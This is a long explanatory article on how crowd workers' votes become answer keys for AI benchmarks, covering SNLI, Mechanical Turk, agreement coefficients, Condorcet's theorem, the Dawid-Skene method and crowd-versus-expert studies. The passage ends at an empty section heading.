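# Crowd workers as judges of truth in AI evaluation: majority labels, annotator bias and how disputes are settled

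## How crowd workers' labels became the answer key

Researchers evaluate language AI systems largely by testing them. They collect items to judge, such as sentence pairs, comments or chatbot answers, record a correct label for each, and count how often the system's label matches. For much of the past two decades, those correct labels came from crowd workers, people who sign up through an online platform and usually earn a small sum per task. Anyone who labels items, including a crowd worker, student or expert, is called an annotator. Annotators often disagree, so test makers also need a way to choose a single label per item, and most often they take a vote. When a developer reports that a model is 90 per cent accurate on such a test, it means that the model's label matched the one that won the vote on 90 per cent of the items.

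### One sentence pair, five votes

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a good example of how crowd workers' labels became the answer key, because its makers documented each step. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe its 570,152 pairs of English sentences. The task for each pair is to decide whether, if the first sentence is true, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

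Bowman's team was the requester, who posts a task, writes its instructions and accepts or rejects the work. The team gave each worker the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers wrote captions. Each new caption was paired with the original, and the pair's first label was the one the writer had intended. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, the team then asked four more workers to each choose one of the three labels.

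One pair matched the caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with the sentence "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The worker who wrote the second sentence meant it as neutral. Of the four other workers, two chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The team used an aggregation rule, which turns several labels into one. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one recorded as correct, so this pair went into the corpus as neutral. The gold labels together make up the answer key. A model that outputs "entailment" for this pair gets no credit, even though one worker chose that label.

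In SNLI, all five votes agreed on 58.3 per cent of the pairs that went through this check. On 2.0 per cent, no label reached three votes, so the team marked those pairs with a dash and left them out of its experiments. The remaining pairs, about 40 per cent, received a gold label that at least one annotator had voted against. In 6.8 per cent of all checked pairs, the majority chose a different label from the person who wrote the sentence.

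The voters were also a much smaller group than the writers. Bowman and colleagues at first admitted workers to the checking task based on their past approval rates, but found that some were guessing at random. They deleted that work and from then on admitted only about 30 workers they trusted, so a few dozen people seem to have cast most of the votes that determined the answer key.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same five-vote rule for MultiNLI, a successor with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing. The voting results were almost identical, with 58.2 per cent unanimous and 1.8 per cent left without a gold label. They hired 387 workers through another platform, Hybrid, and had no demographic information about them. To encourage care, they labelled one per cent of the checking items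 themselves and paid a dollar each time a worker's choice matched theirs. This is a sensible guard against guessing, but on borderline items it also pays workers to predict the researchers' reading.

Answer keys of this kind stay in use for a long time. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists published scores against the SNLI key that rise from 78.2 per cent for one of the 2015 systems to 93.1 per cent in 2021. *Lost in Inference* (2024) returned to SNLI and MultiNLI to test large language models, again without the pairs that had no gold label. An individual annotator's label matched the SNLI gold label only 89.0 per cent of the time, and even that rate is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the gold label. The best systems therefore predict the outcome of the vote better than a typical annotator does. They had also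 trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same corpus, so some of that skill may come from familiarity with how these particular workers wrote and labelled.

### What a split vote can mean

Test makers usually sum up the voting in a figure for inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often annotators give the same label. The plain percentage misleads, because people who guess will sometimes match. The common remedy is a coefficient called kappa:

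κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. SNLI's overall kappa, calculated with a version for more than two annotators, was 0.70. With three labels used almost equally often, chance agreement is about one third, so a kappa of 0.70 means two annotators would give the same label to about 80 per cent of sentence pairs. Agreement was highest for contradiction (0.77) and lowest for neutral (0.60), which lies between the other two labels.

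Kappa measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Sometimes a worker makes a mistake. The vote for contradiction on the umbrella pair looks like one, since a smiling woman in costume could be dressed as a fairy. In other cases the item allows more than one answer. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they describe two. When careful annotators disagree for this reason, without either being mistaken, the disagreement is called label variation. The team wanted one correct label for every pair, so it treated both sentences as describing a single photographed scene, largely to rule out the two-boats reading. The correct label in SNLI therefore depends partly on a convention that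 the team chose before any worker voted.

Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Suppose an item asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and five workers all share the common misconception that it is. All five vote yes, and the gold label is wrong despite perfect agreement. This is a shared error, a mistake that several annotators make for the same reason. Collecting more votes from people with the same misconception only adds support for the wrong label.

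When annotators disagree, a project can take a vote or appoint an adjudicator, a person who decides the gold label. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, read 591 publications that introduced text datasets and recorded how each had arrived at its final labels. Among those where the question arose, 34 per cent used majority voting and 14 per cent had a skilled person settle each item by hand. Some of those that voted (8 per cent) also sent ties to an extra worker or an expert. Only 1 per cent used statistical methods that give more weight to reliable annotators. The largest group, 46 per cent, reported the method unclearly or not at all. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues expect practice elsewhere to be worse.

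### Keys made in advance and answers judged afterwards

The umbrella pair belongs to one of two quite different uses of crowd labels, the one in which annotators finish their work before any system is tested. The answer key costs money once, and anyone can then score any number of systems against it at almost no expense. A wrong gold label penalises every system that answers correctly, for as long as people use the test.

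In the other use, a worker rates an answer that a chatbot has already produced, or picks the better of two chatbots' answers. Nobody can list in advance every acceptable reply to a request for advice or a poem, so there is no answer key and the worker's label is the score. Each label applies only to the text the worker judged, so a new model's answers require a new round of paid judging. Avoiding that recurring cost is one attraction of the model judge, a language model that labels or grades items in place of a person.

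In both uses, some items ask for a fact that can be checked by other means, while others ask for a judgement. An atlas settles the question about Sydney, and a vote on it is only evidence, good or bad, of the right answer. No reference work can settle whether a comment is offensive. If the test is meant to capture how a certain public would take the comment, that public's reactions are close to being the thing measured, and it matters a great deal who the five workers were.

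Many items, including sentence pairs, lie somewhere in between. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, explains that non-experts labelled SNLI without an annotation manual, so its labels reflect their intuitive judgements of what each sentence means. He and his colleagues also checked 100 pairs from the test set by hand and found that 47 required commonsense knowledge, such as knowing that people make snow angels by playing in snow. Even so, some answers to in-between items are better than others. Klie and colleagues observe that it is often much easier to see that a label is wrong than to name the single right one.

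### Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

SNLI's workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the best-known source of crowd labels. According to IEEE Spectrum, Amazon first used the system for its own operations, then opened it to other businesses in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that were easy for people but hard for computers. Its launch slogan was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder.

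The unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Amazon's guide to the service gives the example of categorising 10,000 images, which a requester would split into 10,000 HITs for hundreds of workers to share. The requester also set how many different workers could complete each HIT. Setting that number to five produces five independent votes on one item, and Amazon recommended such repetition for checking quality and for spotting biases in subjective questions. Requesters could limit a task to workers with certain qualifications, such as a location or a record of good work.

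Workers were paid only if the requester approved their answers. If the requester neither approved nor rejected an answer, it was approved automatically after a set delay. Amazon took no part in the decision. Its guidance, *Approving and rejecting work*, urged requesters to reject only work that showed no effort, and never to punish a worker for misreading unclear instructions. It added that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". A low rating could shut them out of later tasks. Klie and colleagues found that 26 per cent of the dataset papers with human annotators had screened workers by measures such as past approvals. Some requesters also estimate a worker's quality by how far his or her labels stray from the majority. A worker who honestly disagrees with the majority then does better to guess what the others will say, which raises agreement without making any label more accurate.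 Kauffman (2026), who spent years as a worker and organiser on the platform, recounts workers' complaints about the system, including mass rejections of finished work, in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*.

Language researchers began using Amazon Mechanical Turk around 2008, when a comparison by Snow and colleagues suggested that crowd labels could approach expert labels in quality. By 2010 Callison-Burch and Dredze had published basic advice on quality control, which was to ask several workers about each item and include some items with known answers. The main appeal was scale. The hand-labelled inference tests that preceded SNLI held fewer than a thousand examples each, and a later one offered 4,500 training pairs, far too few for the neural networks that researchers wanted to train. Mechanical Turk let a university group collect more than half a million.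 Tasks often paid only a few cents (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*).

Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed the service permanently on 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject work already submitted, after which approval was automatic. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon labelling products, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI. Amazon gave no specific reason. The answer keys still exist, and anyone can download SNLI and score a model on it. But researchers can no longer send a doubtful item back to workers on the platform where it was labelled.

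### Who does the work now

Some of this work continues on other crowd platforms. Prolific, which recruits participants for research studies and also runs a service for AI tasks, advertises proof that its workers are people. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific lists identity checks and bot detection, and promises to credit researchers double the cost of any submission that its checks flag as the work of an AI agent.

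A human account holder can still give the question to a chatbot. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched ChatGPT histories donated by workers with 712,930 of their submissions on one research platform. Workers used AI assistance in only 1 per cent of submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of those. Requesters almost always paid for the assisted work, even where they had forbidden AI. Half of the assisted work consisted of bounded responses, which the platform's detector for open-ended text did not cover. Choosing one of three labels is a bounded response, so the findings suggest that AI-assisted labels in answer keys are rare but may be hard to detect.

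The other successors are firms that hire professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that place coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists with AI developers to train and evaluate models for up to $150 an hour. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, says the company has a network of more than five million experts and a valuation of $20 billion. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in late November that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027.

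Items have become much longer with the new workforce. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tax work, with 50 simulated assignments and 1,789 files. In one assignment, a client wants to know which of two closing dates for the sale of her home would be better for tax. An agent correctly replied that either date would preserve her tax break, but didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale slipped. That date can be checked, but how many marks the agent should lose for the omission is a judgement, and two tax advisers could disagree about it as readily as five crowd workers did about a woman with an umbrella.

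## The mathematics of voting: when agreement implies correctness

A vote among annotators improves an answer key only if the winning label is more likely to be correct than a single annotator's label. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about when this happens. Few annotation projects meet all of its conditions, and each unmet condition can lead annotators to agree on a wrong label.

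### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no. Condorcet's premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives them, are that one answer is correct however people vote, that every voter has the same chance p of being right, and that p is more than one half. The voters' errors must also be independent, so that learning of one voter's mistake gives no clue to whether the next voter made it too. Under these conditions, each addition to an odd-sized crowd makes its majority more reliable, and the chance of a correct verdict approaches 100 per cent as the crowd grows. For n voters, that chance is

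P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those k voters form a majority.

If voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three of a group of three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority of five is right 83.7 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven 92.2 per cent. Adding two voters to the first three changes the result only if those three split two to one and both new voters side with the minority. This corrects a wrong majority on 9.3 per cent of items and overturns a right one on 4.0 per cent, which accounts for the gain from three voters to five.

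If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three such voters is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and a majority of five only 31.7 per cent. The formula also fits SNLI's rule of three votes out of five, because it gives the chance that the correct label gets at least three votes. SNLI has three labels rather than two, but this only means that the wrong votes may split, leaving no winner.

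Voters also differ in skill, and adding weaker ones can make a group less accurate. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a committee with two people who are right 60 per cent of the time. The majority of that committee is right on 79.2 per cent of questions, because the two weaker members can outvote the expert.

The premise that a correct answer exists is easier to accept for a question about the capital of Australia than for one about whether a comment is offensive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some judgements of taste may express desires, with no fact to make them right or wrong, and some questions are too ambiguous to have one standard of correctness. More careful wording can sometimes give such a question a correct answer. For example, "Would most adults in Ohio find this comment offensive?" has a correct answer that does not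 depend on which five people a project hires. If the project picks Ohio adults at random and asks for their own reactions, p is the share of Ohio adults who hold the majority view, which is above one half by definition. If the project recruits its crowd elsewhere, p may not be above one half.

### When voters make the same mistake

Crowd workers usually label items at home, without seeing one another's answers, but their errors may not be independent, because people who never communicate can still go wrong for the same reason. They read the same instructions and the same misleading sentence, and they often share a language and half-remembered facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and they usually make errors cluster. If one worker gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too.

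A simple model shows how much this matters. On 30 per cent of items, all voters adopt one shared reading, which is right 70 per cent of the time. On the other 70 per cent they judge independently, each again with 70 per cent accuracy. Every individual is still right on 70 per cent of items overall. An unlimited crowd would be right on all the items that it judges independently, but on the shared ones it is no better than a single voter:

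0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91

The accuracy of the project's answer key cannot exceed 91 per cent, however many people the project hires. With five voters, the majority is right 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent if their errors were independent.

The shared readings also change how likely a unanimous vote is to be right. The table gives the chance that the winning label is right for each possible split among five voters on a yes-or-no item.

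| Vote | Errors always independent | Shared reading on 30 per cent of items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 78.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

When workers may share the same reading of an item, a four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one. The dissenting vote shows that the workers judged independently, while five identical votes may be one opinion counted five times. Real votes are rarely this clear-cut, but a requester who discards split items and keeps unanimous ones can't be sure of keeping the correct ones.

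The result can be worse if the copying happens person by person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model with an "opinion leader" whom each voter copies with some probability. Suppose that probability is 30 per cent, and the leader and the voters' own judgement are each right 70 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they judge independently and correctly, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because this is below one half, the majority of a large enough crowd will almost certainly be wrong too. As the crowd grows, its accuracy therefore approaches 70 per cent, the same as the leader's alone.

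Voting can also do little to improve accuracy when items vary in difficulty, even if no annotator copies another. Suppose annotators get 90 per cent of easy items right but only 20 per cent of trick questions, and the test has five easy items for every two trick questions. Their average accuracy is again 70 per cent. With five votes per item, the answer key is right on 99 per cent of the easy items but only 6 per cent of the trick questions, or 72 per cent overall. For voting to work well, annotators therefore need to be right more than half the time on each kind of item, not just on average.

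Some real crowds seem to hit this kind of ceiling. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013) compared majority votes with gold labels on ten public datasets. In one, 39 workers judged whether each of the same 108 photographs of waterbirds showed a duck. The majority was right on only 75.9 per cent. Condorcet's formula predicts about 90 per cent for 39 independent voters who are each right just 60 per cent of the time. Either the workers individually did little better than chance, or many of them misjudged the same birds. Shared mistakes seem more likely, since several waterbirds closely resemble ducks.

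### Kappa, alpha and the limits of agreement

Most projects cannot check their gold labels against a known truth, so they report how much the annotators agree. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat agreement as evidence of reliability, since annotators who keep giving the same labels have probably understood the guidelines in the same way. Agreement does not guarantee that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture the truth about what they describe, because annotators can consistently give the same wrong label.

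Raw agreement is a poor measure even of reliability, because annotators who rarely use one of the labels will agree most of the time anyway. Kappa, the coefficient reported for SNLI, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the standard version for two annotators, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. For each label, it multiplies the share of items to which the first annotator gave that label by the share to which the second did, then adds up the products.

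Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and each flags five as abusive, but they pick entirely different comments. They agree on the 90 comments that neither flagged, and 90 per cent sounds impressive. Chance agreement, however, is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

The annotators agree slightly less often than two people would if each flagged five comments at random, so they have no common idea of what counts as abusive.

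Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item. D_e is the expected disagreement between two labels picked at random from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them. In the example, the pool holds 10 flags and 190 non-flags, so the chance that two random picks differ is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or about 0.0955. The observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is also about −0.05.

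Alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa. It handles any number of annotators and missing labels, which suits crowd work, where few people label every item. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point scale, a common choice is to square the difference between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Artstein and Poesio warn that different ways of weighting disagreement produce different alphas from the same labels, which makes it hard to say what counts as a good score.

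Neither kappa nor alpha can detect an error that both annotators share. If both flag every comment that contains a swear word, including affectionate ones, and let politely worded threats pass, they agree on all 100 comments and both coefficients equal 1, a perfect score. The coefficients correct for the agreement that random labelling would produce, but not for agreement that comes from a shared prejudice, because their formulas contain no term for the truth.

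A low agreement score does not prove that the final labels are bad, either. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good gold labels, partly because kappa falls when nearly all items belong to one category. They calculate that two annotators with 90 per cent accuracy would have a kappa of −0.053 on a task where 95 per cent of items share a label. That figure assumes the two agree on 90 per cent of items. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent and have a kappa of about 0.25, still far below what most researchers would accept.

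Condorcet's theorem shows how a majority can be right even when annotators agree little more than chance would predict. Annotators who are independently right 60 per cent of the time on a balanced yes-or-no task agree with one another on only 52 per cent of items, for a kappa of 0.04, but the majority of 101 such annotators would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Artstein and Poesio describe reliability as a prerequisite for validity, which is reasonable for individual annotators' labels. A large vote can still produce a valid answer key from unreliable individual labels if the errors are independent, but the agreement score alone cannot establish that independence.

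### Why patterned errors do more harm than random ones

Researchers in computational linguistics have long treated a kappa of 0.8 as a sign that labels are good enough to use, and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested this rule of thumb by simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. Simulation let them compare a system's score against the annotators' labels with its score against the truth, which real datasets do not allow.

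They generated 3,000 items, each with one observable feature and a true label from a set of five. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items, and tested it on the other 1,000. By varying the number of errors, they produced 200 versions of the data, with kappas from 0 to 1. The simulated annotators made random mistakes in some simulations and overused the rarest of the five labels in others.

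When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the truth than against the annotators' labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so the network mostly didn't reproduce them. Its correct answers then counted as errors wherever the test label was wrong, which made the reported score too low.

When the annotators overused a label, the reported score could be too high. The network learned to overuse the same label, and this raised its score because the same kind of annotator had labelled the test set. The kappa needed to rule this out depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. With a very strong link, inflated scores appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong links, they appeared at values that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak link they could appear even above 0.8.

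A single agreement figure cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how often annotators disagree, without showing how they disagree. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label helps predict the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern. Finding no association is weaker evidence, since a small sample may hide one. The test also misses mistakes that both annotators share, because it excludes items on which they agree.

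The best SNLI systems may have gained in the same way from learning their annotators' habits, and nothing in their scores would reveal it.

### The Dawid-Skene method

It makes sense to give more weight to the votes of more accurate annotators, but we don't know how accurate each annotator is as long as we don't know the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the correct labels together. They considered a medical problem in which several doctors question the same patient and record different answers, and nobody knows the true one.

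Start with the easier half of the problem, in which the error rates are known. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories, of which category 1 covers 20 per cent of items and category 2 covers 80 per cent. Two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. When an item truly belongs to category 1, the three annotators give the labels observed here with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. When it belongs to category 2, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. Multiplying each set by the share of items in that category gives

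Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The item belongs to category 1 with probability 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11 per cent, even though category 1 won the vote two to one. This is partly because category 2 is much more common. If the categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 34 per cent, because the third annotator is much more accurate than the other two.

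The method finds the error rates by alternating between estimating the correct labels and estimating each annotator's accuracy. In a simplified example, five annotators, A to E, judge whether ten comments are abusive. Each annotator is assumed to have the same accuracy on both labels, and the two labels are assumed to be equally common.

1. Take a majority vote on every comment as a provisional key. On comment 10, A and B choose "abusive" and the other three choose "not abusive", so the provisional label is "not abusive".
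2. Compare each annotator with the key. A and B match it on nine comments out of ten, C on eight, and D and E on six each.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the labels. An annotator with 90 per cent accuracy shifts the odds by 0.9 / 0.1, or nine to one. A and B together favour "abusive" by 81 to 1. C favours "not abusive" by 4 to 1, and D and E by 1.5 to 1 each, for a combined 9 to 1. The net odds are 9 to 1 that comment 10 is abusive, and its label changes.
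4. Compare the annotators with the new key. A and B now match it on all ten comments, C on seven, and D and E on five each, no better than guessing.
5. Repeat until the estimates settle. Here the labels do not change again.

The full method carries the probabilities forward at each round instead of choosing a single label, and it estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each true label. That lets it correct for bias as well as carelessness. Someone who flags comments far too readily may often disagree with colleagues, but their "harmless" labels are very probably correct. The method also gives a probability for every gold label, which a kappa for the whole dataset does not. When Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowd labels for the meanings of words in context, it assigned high certainty to most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.

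That certainty holds only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, an assumption Dawid and Skene's method shares with Condorcet's theorem. In a second example, the errors are not independent. Three annotators judge ten comments. A and B flag every comment that contains a swear word and no others. C reads for meaning and is always right. Five comments contain swear words, but two of these are friendly, and two of the five without swear words are polite threats. A and B therefore make the same four mistakes.

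In the first round, A and B win every vote. Measured against the resulting key, they appear 100 per cent accurate and C appears 60 per cent accurate, when in fact C is 100 per cent accurate and A and B are 60 per cent accurate. The next round gives A and B still more weight, so the labels stay the same and the method stops. Four comments are left with wrong labels, and the only annotator who got them right has a low accuracy estimate. A requester who dismisses workers with low estimated accuracy will dismiss C.

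Two independent annotators who were each right 60 per cent of the time would agree on about half of the comments, and the chance that they would agree on all ten is roughly 1 in 700. A shared habit would easily explain the agreement, but the model doesn't account for shared habits, so under the model by far the most likely explanation is that both annotators are right. Hiring more workers with the same habit strengthens this mistaken conclusion. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge an extreme form of the problem, in which the method cannot separate truth from lies because too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

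Items with known answers can avoid this circularity because they measure accuracy against something other than the annotators' own consensus, but they must include the kind of item on which people share a mistake. If the requester checks the three annotators only on the six comments where they all agree, each gets full marks. Including a few friendly insults and polite threats among the check items would reveal A and B's mistakes.

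Later models relax some of the method's assumptions. The model in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) allows items to differ in how hard they are, how well they separate good annotators from poor ones, and how easy they are to guess. The paper calls the inferred category a "consensus", which is fitting because the estimate still comes only from the annotators' labels. *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) applied the weighting idea to scores for machine translations, estimating how harsh and how precise each worker was. With five workers per translation, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the reference scores, against 0.65 for a plain average of standardised scores. Each reference score was an average across 15 workers who had passed a quality check. The model saves money by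 using a small crowd to predict a larger crowd's scores, but any bias common to both crowds would go unnoticed.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way around the problem is to ask annotators for more than a label. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. Their rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes overall.

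In their main example, people vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most vote yes, probably because they know that Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and realise that many others will be misled. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while the no voters expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for the yes vote is therefore higher than the actual yes vote. This makes no, the correct answer, "surprisingly popular", meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted.

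Prelec and colleagues proved that weighting votes by confidence cannot solve the problem in general. Their proof uses idealised respondents who share background knowledge, each receive one piece of private evidence, and reason perfectly from both. In the model, the false claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can produce the same votes and confidence as the true claim that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

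| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual vote for yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted vote for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions differ only in the predictions. A rule that used only votes and confidence could not get both right, because it would have to give opposite answers from the same inputs.

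The rule works in the model because an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Respondents know roughly how the vote would go in either case but are unsure which case they are in, so their predictions fall between the two. The actual vote for the correct answer is at the upper end of that range, so it exceeds the average prediction. For yes-or-no questions, Prelec and colleagues proved that this always happens with an unlimited number of ideal respondents, unless all of them vote for the correct answer. Questions with more options require extra assumptions and a more complicated calculation.

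In experiments with 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The benefit was clearest when most people shared the same partial knowledge. Art professionals judging whether modern artworks had a market price above $30,000 knew that expensive works are rare and tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. As Condorcet's theorem implies, majority voting amplifies error when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Here, each professional had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and the vote counted that consideration repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the panel to call a work expensive before classifying it that way.

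The gains were smaller with crowd workers. The rule cut errors by 48 per cent on questions about state capitals put to students and others at two American universities. It cut them by 14 per cent on 80 general-knowledge questions put to 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, although Prelec's team had chosen those questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The workers' average predictions lay between 40 and 60 per cent on 81 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent in the other studies. The rule rarely overturns a majority when predictions are so close to an even split.

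The rule also depends on people having a fair idea of what others know. Suppose that 90 per cent of a crowd know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and expect 97 per cent of others to know it too. The remaining 10 per cent choose Sydney and predict an even split. The average predicted vote for Canberra is 92.3 per cent, more than the 90 per cent it gets, so the rule picks Sydney as the surprisingly popular answer. The informed majority loses because it overestimated how widely its knowledge is shared. The rule would also fail if everyone believed the answer was Sydney, because there would be no informed minority to find. Prelec and colleagues therefore claim only that the rule finds the best answer supported by the crowd's evidence, which may be misleading.

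Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the rule needs no record of how each annotator performed on other items, and it can select a minority's answer where their method would have given that minority less weight. However, it requires a second question on every item. It also makes sense only when votes are used as evidence of something else. If the aim is to measure the public's reaction, the fact that nobody predicted a result is no reason to change it.

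## Crowd labels checked against experts and known answers

Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is reliable if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently, but researchers cannot tell from the votes alone whether either condition holds. They can test a crowd more directly by giving it items that experts have already labelled and counting how often the labels match. Crowds come close to experts on short questions about everyday language. Results conflict on news and politics, partly because the experts disagree with each other.

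### Five language tasks for $25.82

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and paid ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label each item. They collected 21,690 labels for $25.82.

| Task | Items | Result with ten workers | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotions in headlines | 100 headlines, seven ratings each | 0.69 correlation with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
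| Rating how similar two words are | 30 pairs | 0.952 correlation with published scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Textual entailment | 800 sentence pairs | 89.7% match with expert key | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Putting two events in order | 462 pairs | 94% match with expert key | None for this version of the task |
| Choosing the meaning of "president" | 177 passages | 99.4% match with expert key | 98% for the best software |

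In the emotion task, workers read news headlines and rated each from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They also rated how positive or negative each headline was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines, so Snow's team could measure how closely one expert's ratings followed the average of the other five. The correlation was 0.60, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation for a single worker was 0.43, but the average of four workers reached 0.61, slightly better than one expert. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten workers fell short on fear.

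This comparison is between the average of several workers' ratings and a single expert's ratings. Averaging removes individual quirks and would help experts too, so four experts would presumably still beat four workers. The case for using crowd workers is that they are cheap, since a dollar bought 3,500 emotion ratings.

The entailment task was similar to SNLI's but simpler. Workers read two sentences and answered yes or no to whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that a government plans to raise oil prices. The majority answer of ten workers matched the expert key 89.7 per cent of the time. A single expert was probably more accurate than that. Experts agreed with each other on 91 per cent of one part of the dataset and 96 per cent of another, and two experts disagree whenever only one of them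 is wrong. If their errors are independent, experts who agree on 91 per cent of yes-or-no items are each right on about 95 per cent.

In the word-sense task, workers decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the president of the United States. Their majority disagreed with the expert key only once, on a sentence in which the Egyptian president said he would visit Libya. The key wrongly labelled him the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected that label. With the key corrected, the crowd scored 100 per cent.

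Snow's team picked tasks that non-experts could learn easily, and simplified the one on the order of events. Experts had labelled that task using fourteen relations, including "during" and "includes", and had agreed 77 per cent of the time. The workers only had to say which of two events came first, and they saw only pairs that the expert key listed as strictly before or strictly after. Their labels matched the key 94 per cent of the time, but that figure excludes the relations that are harder to judge.

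### Correcting for each worker's habits

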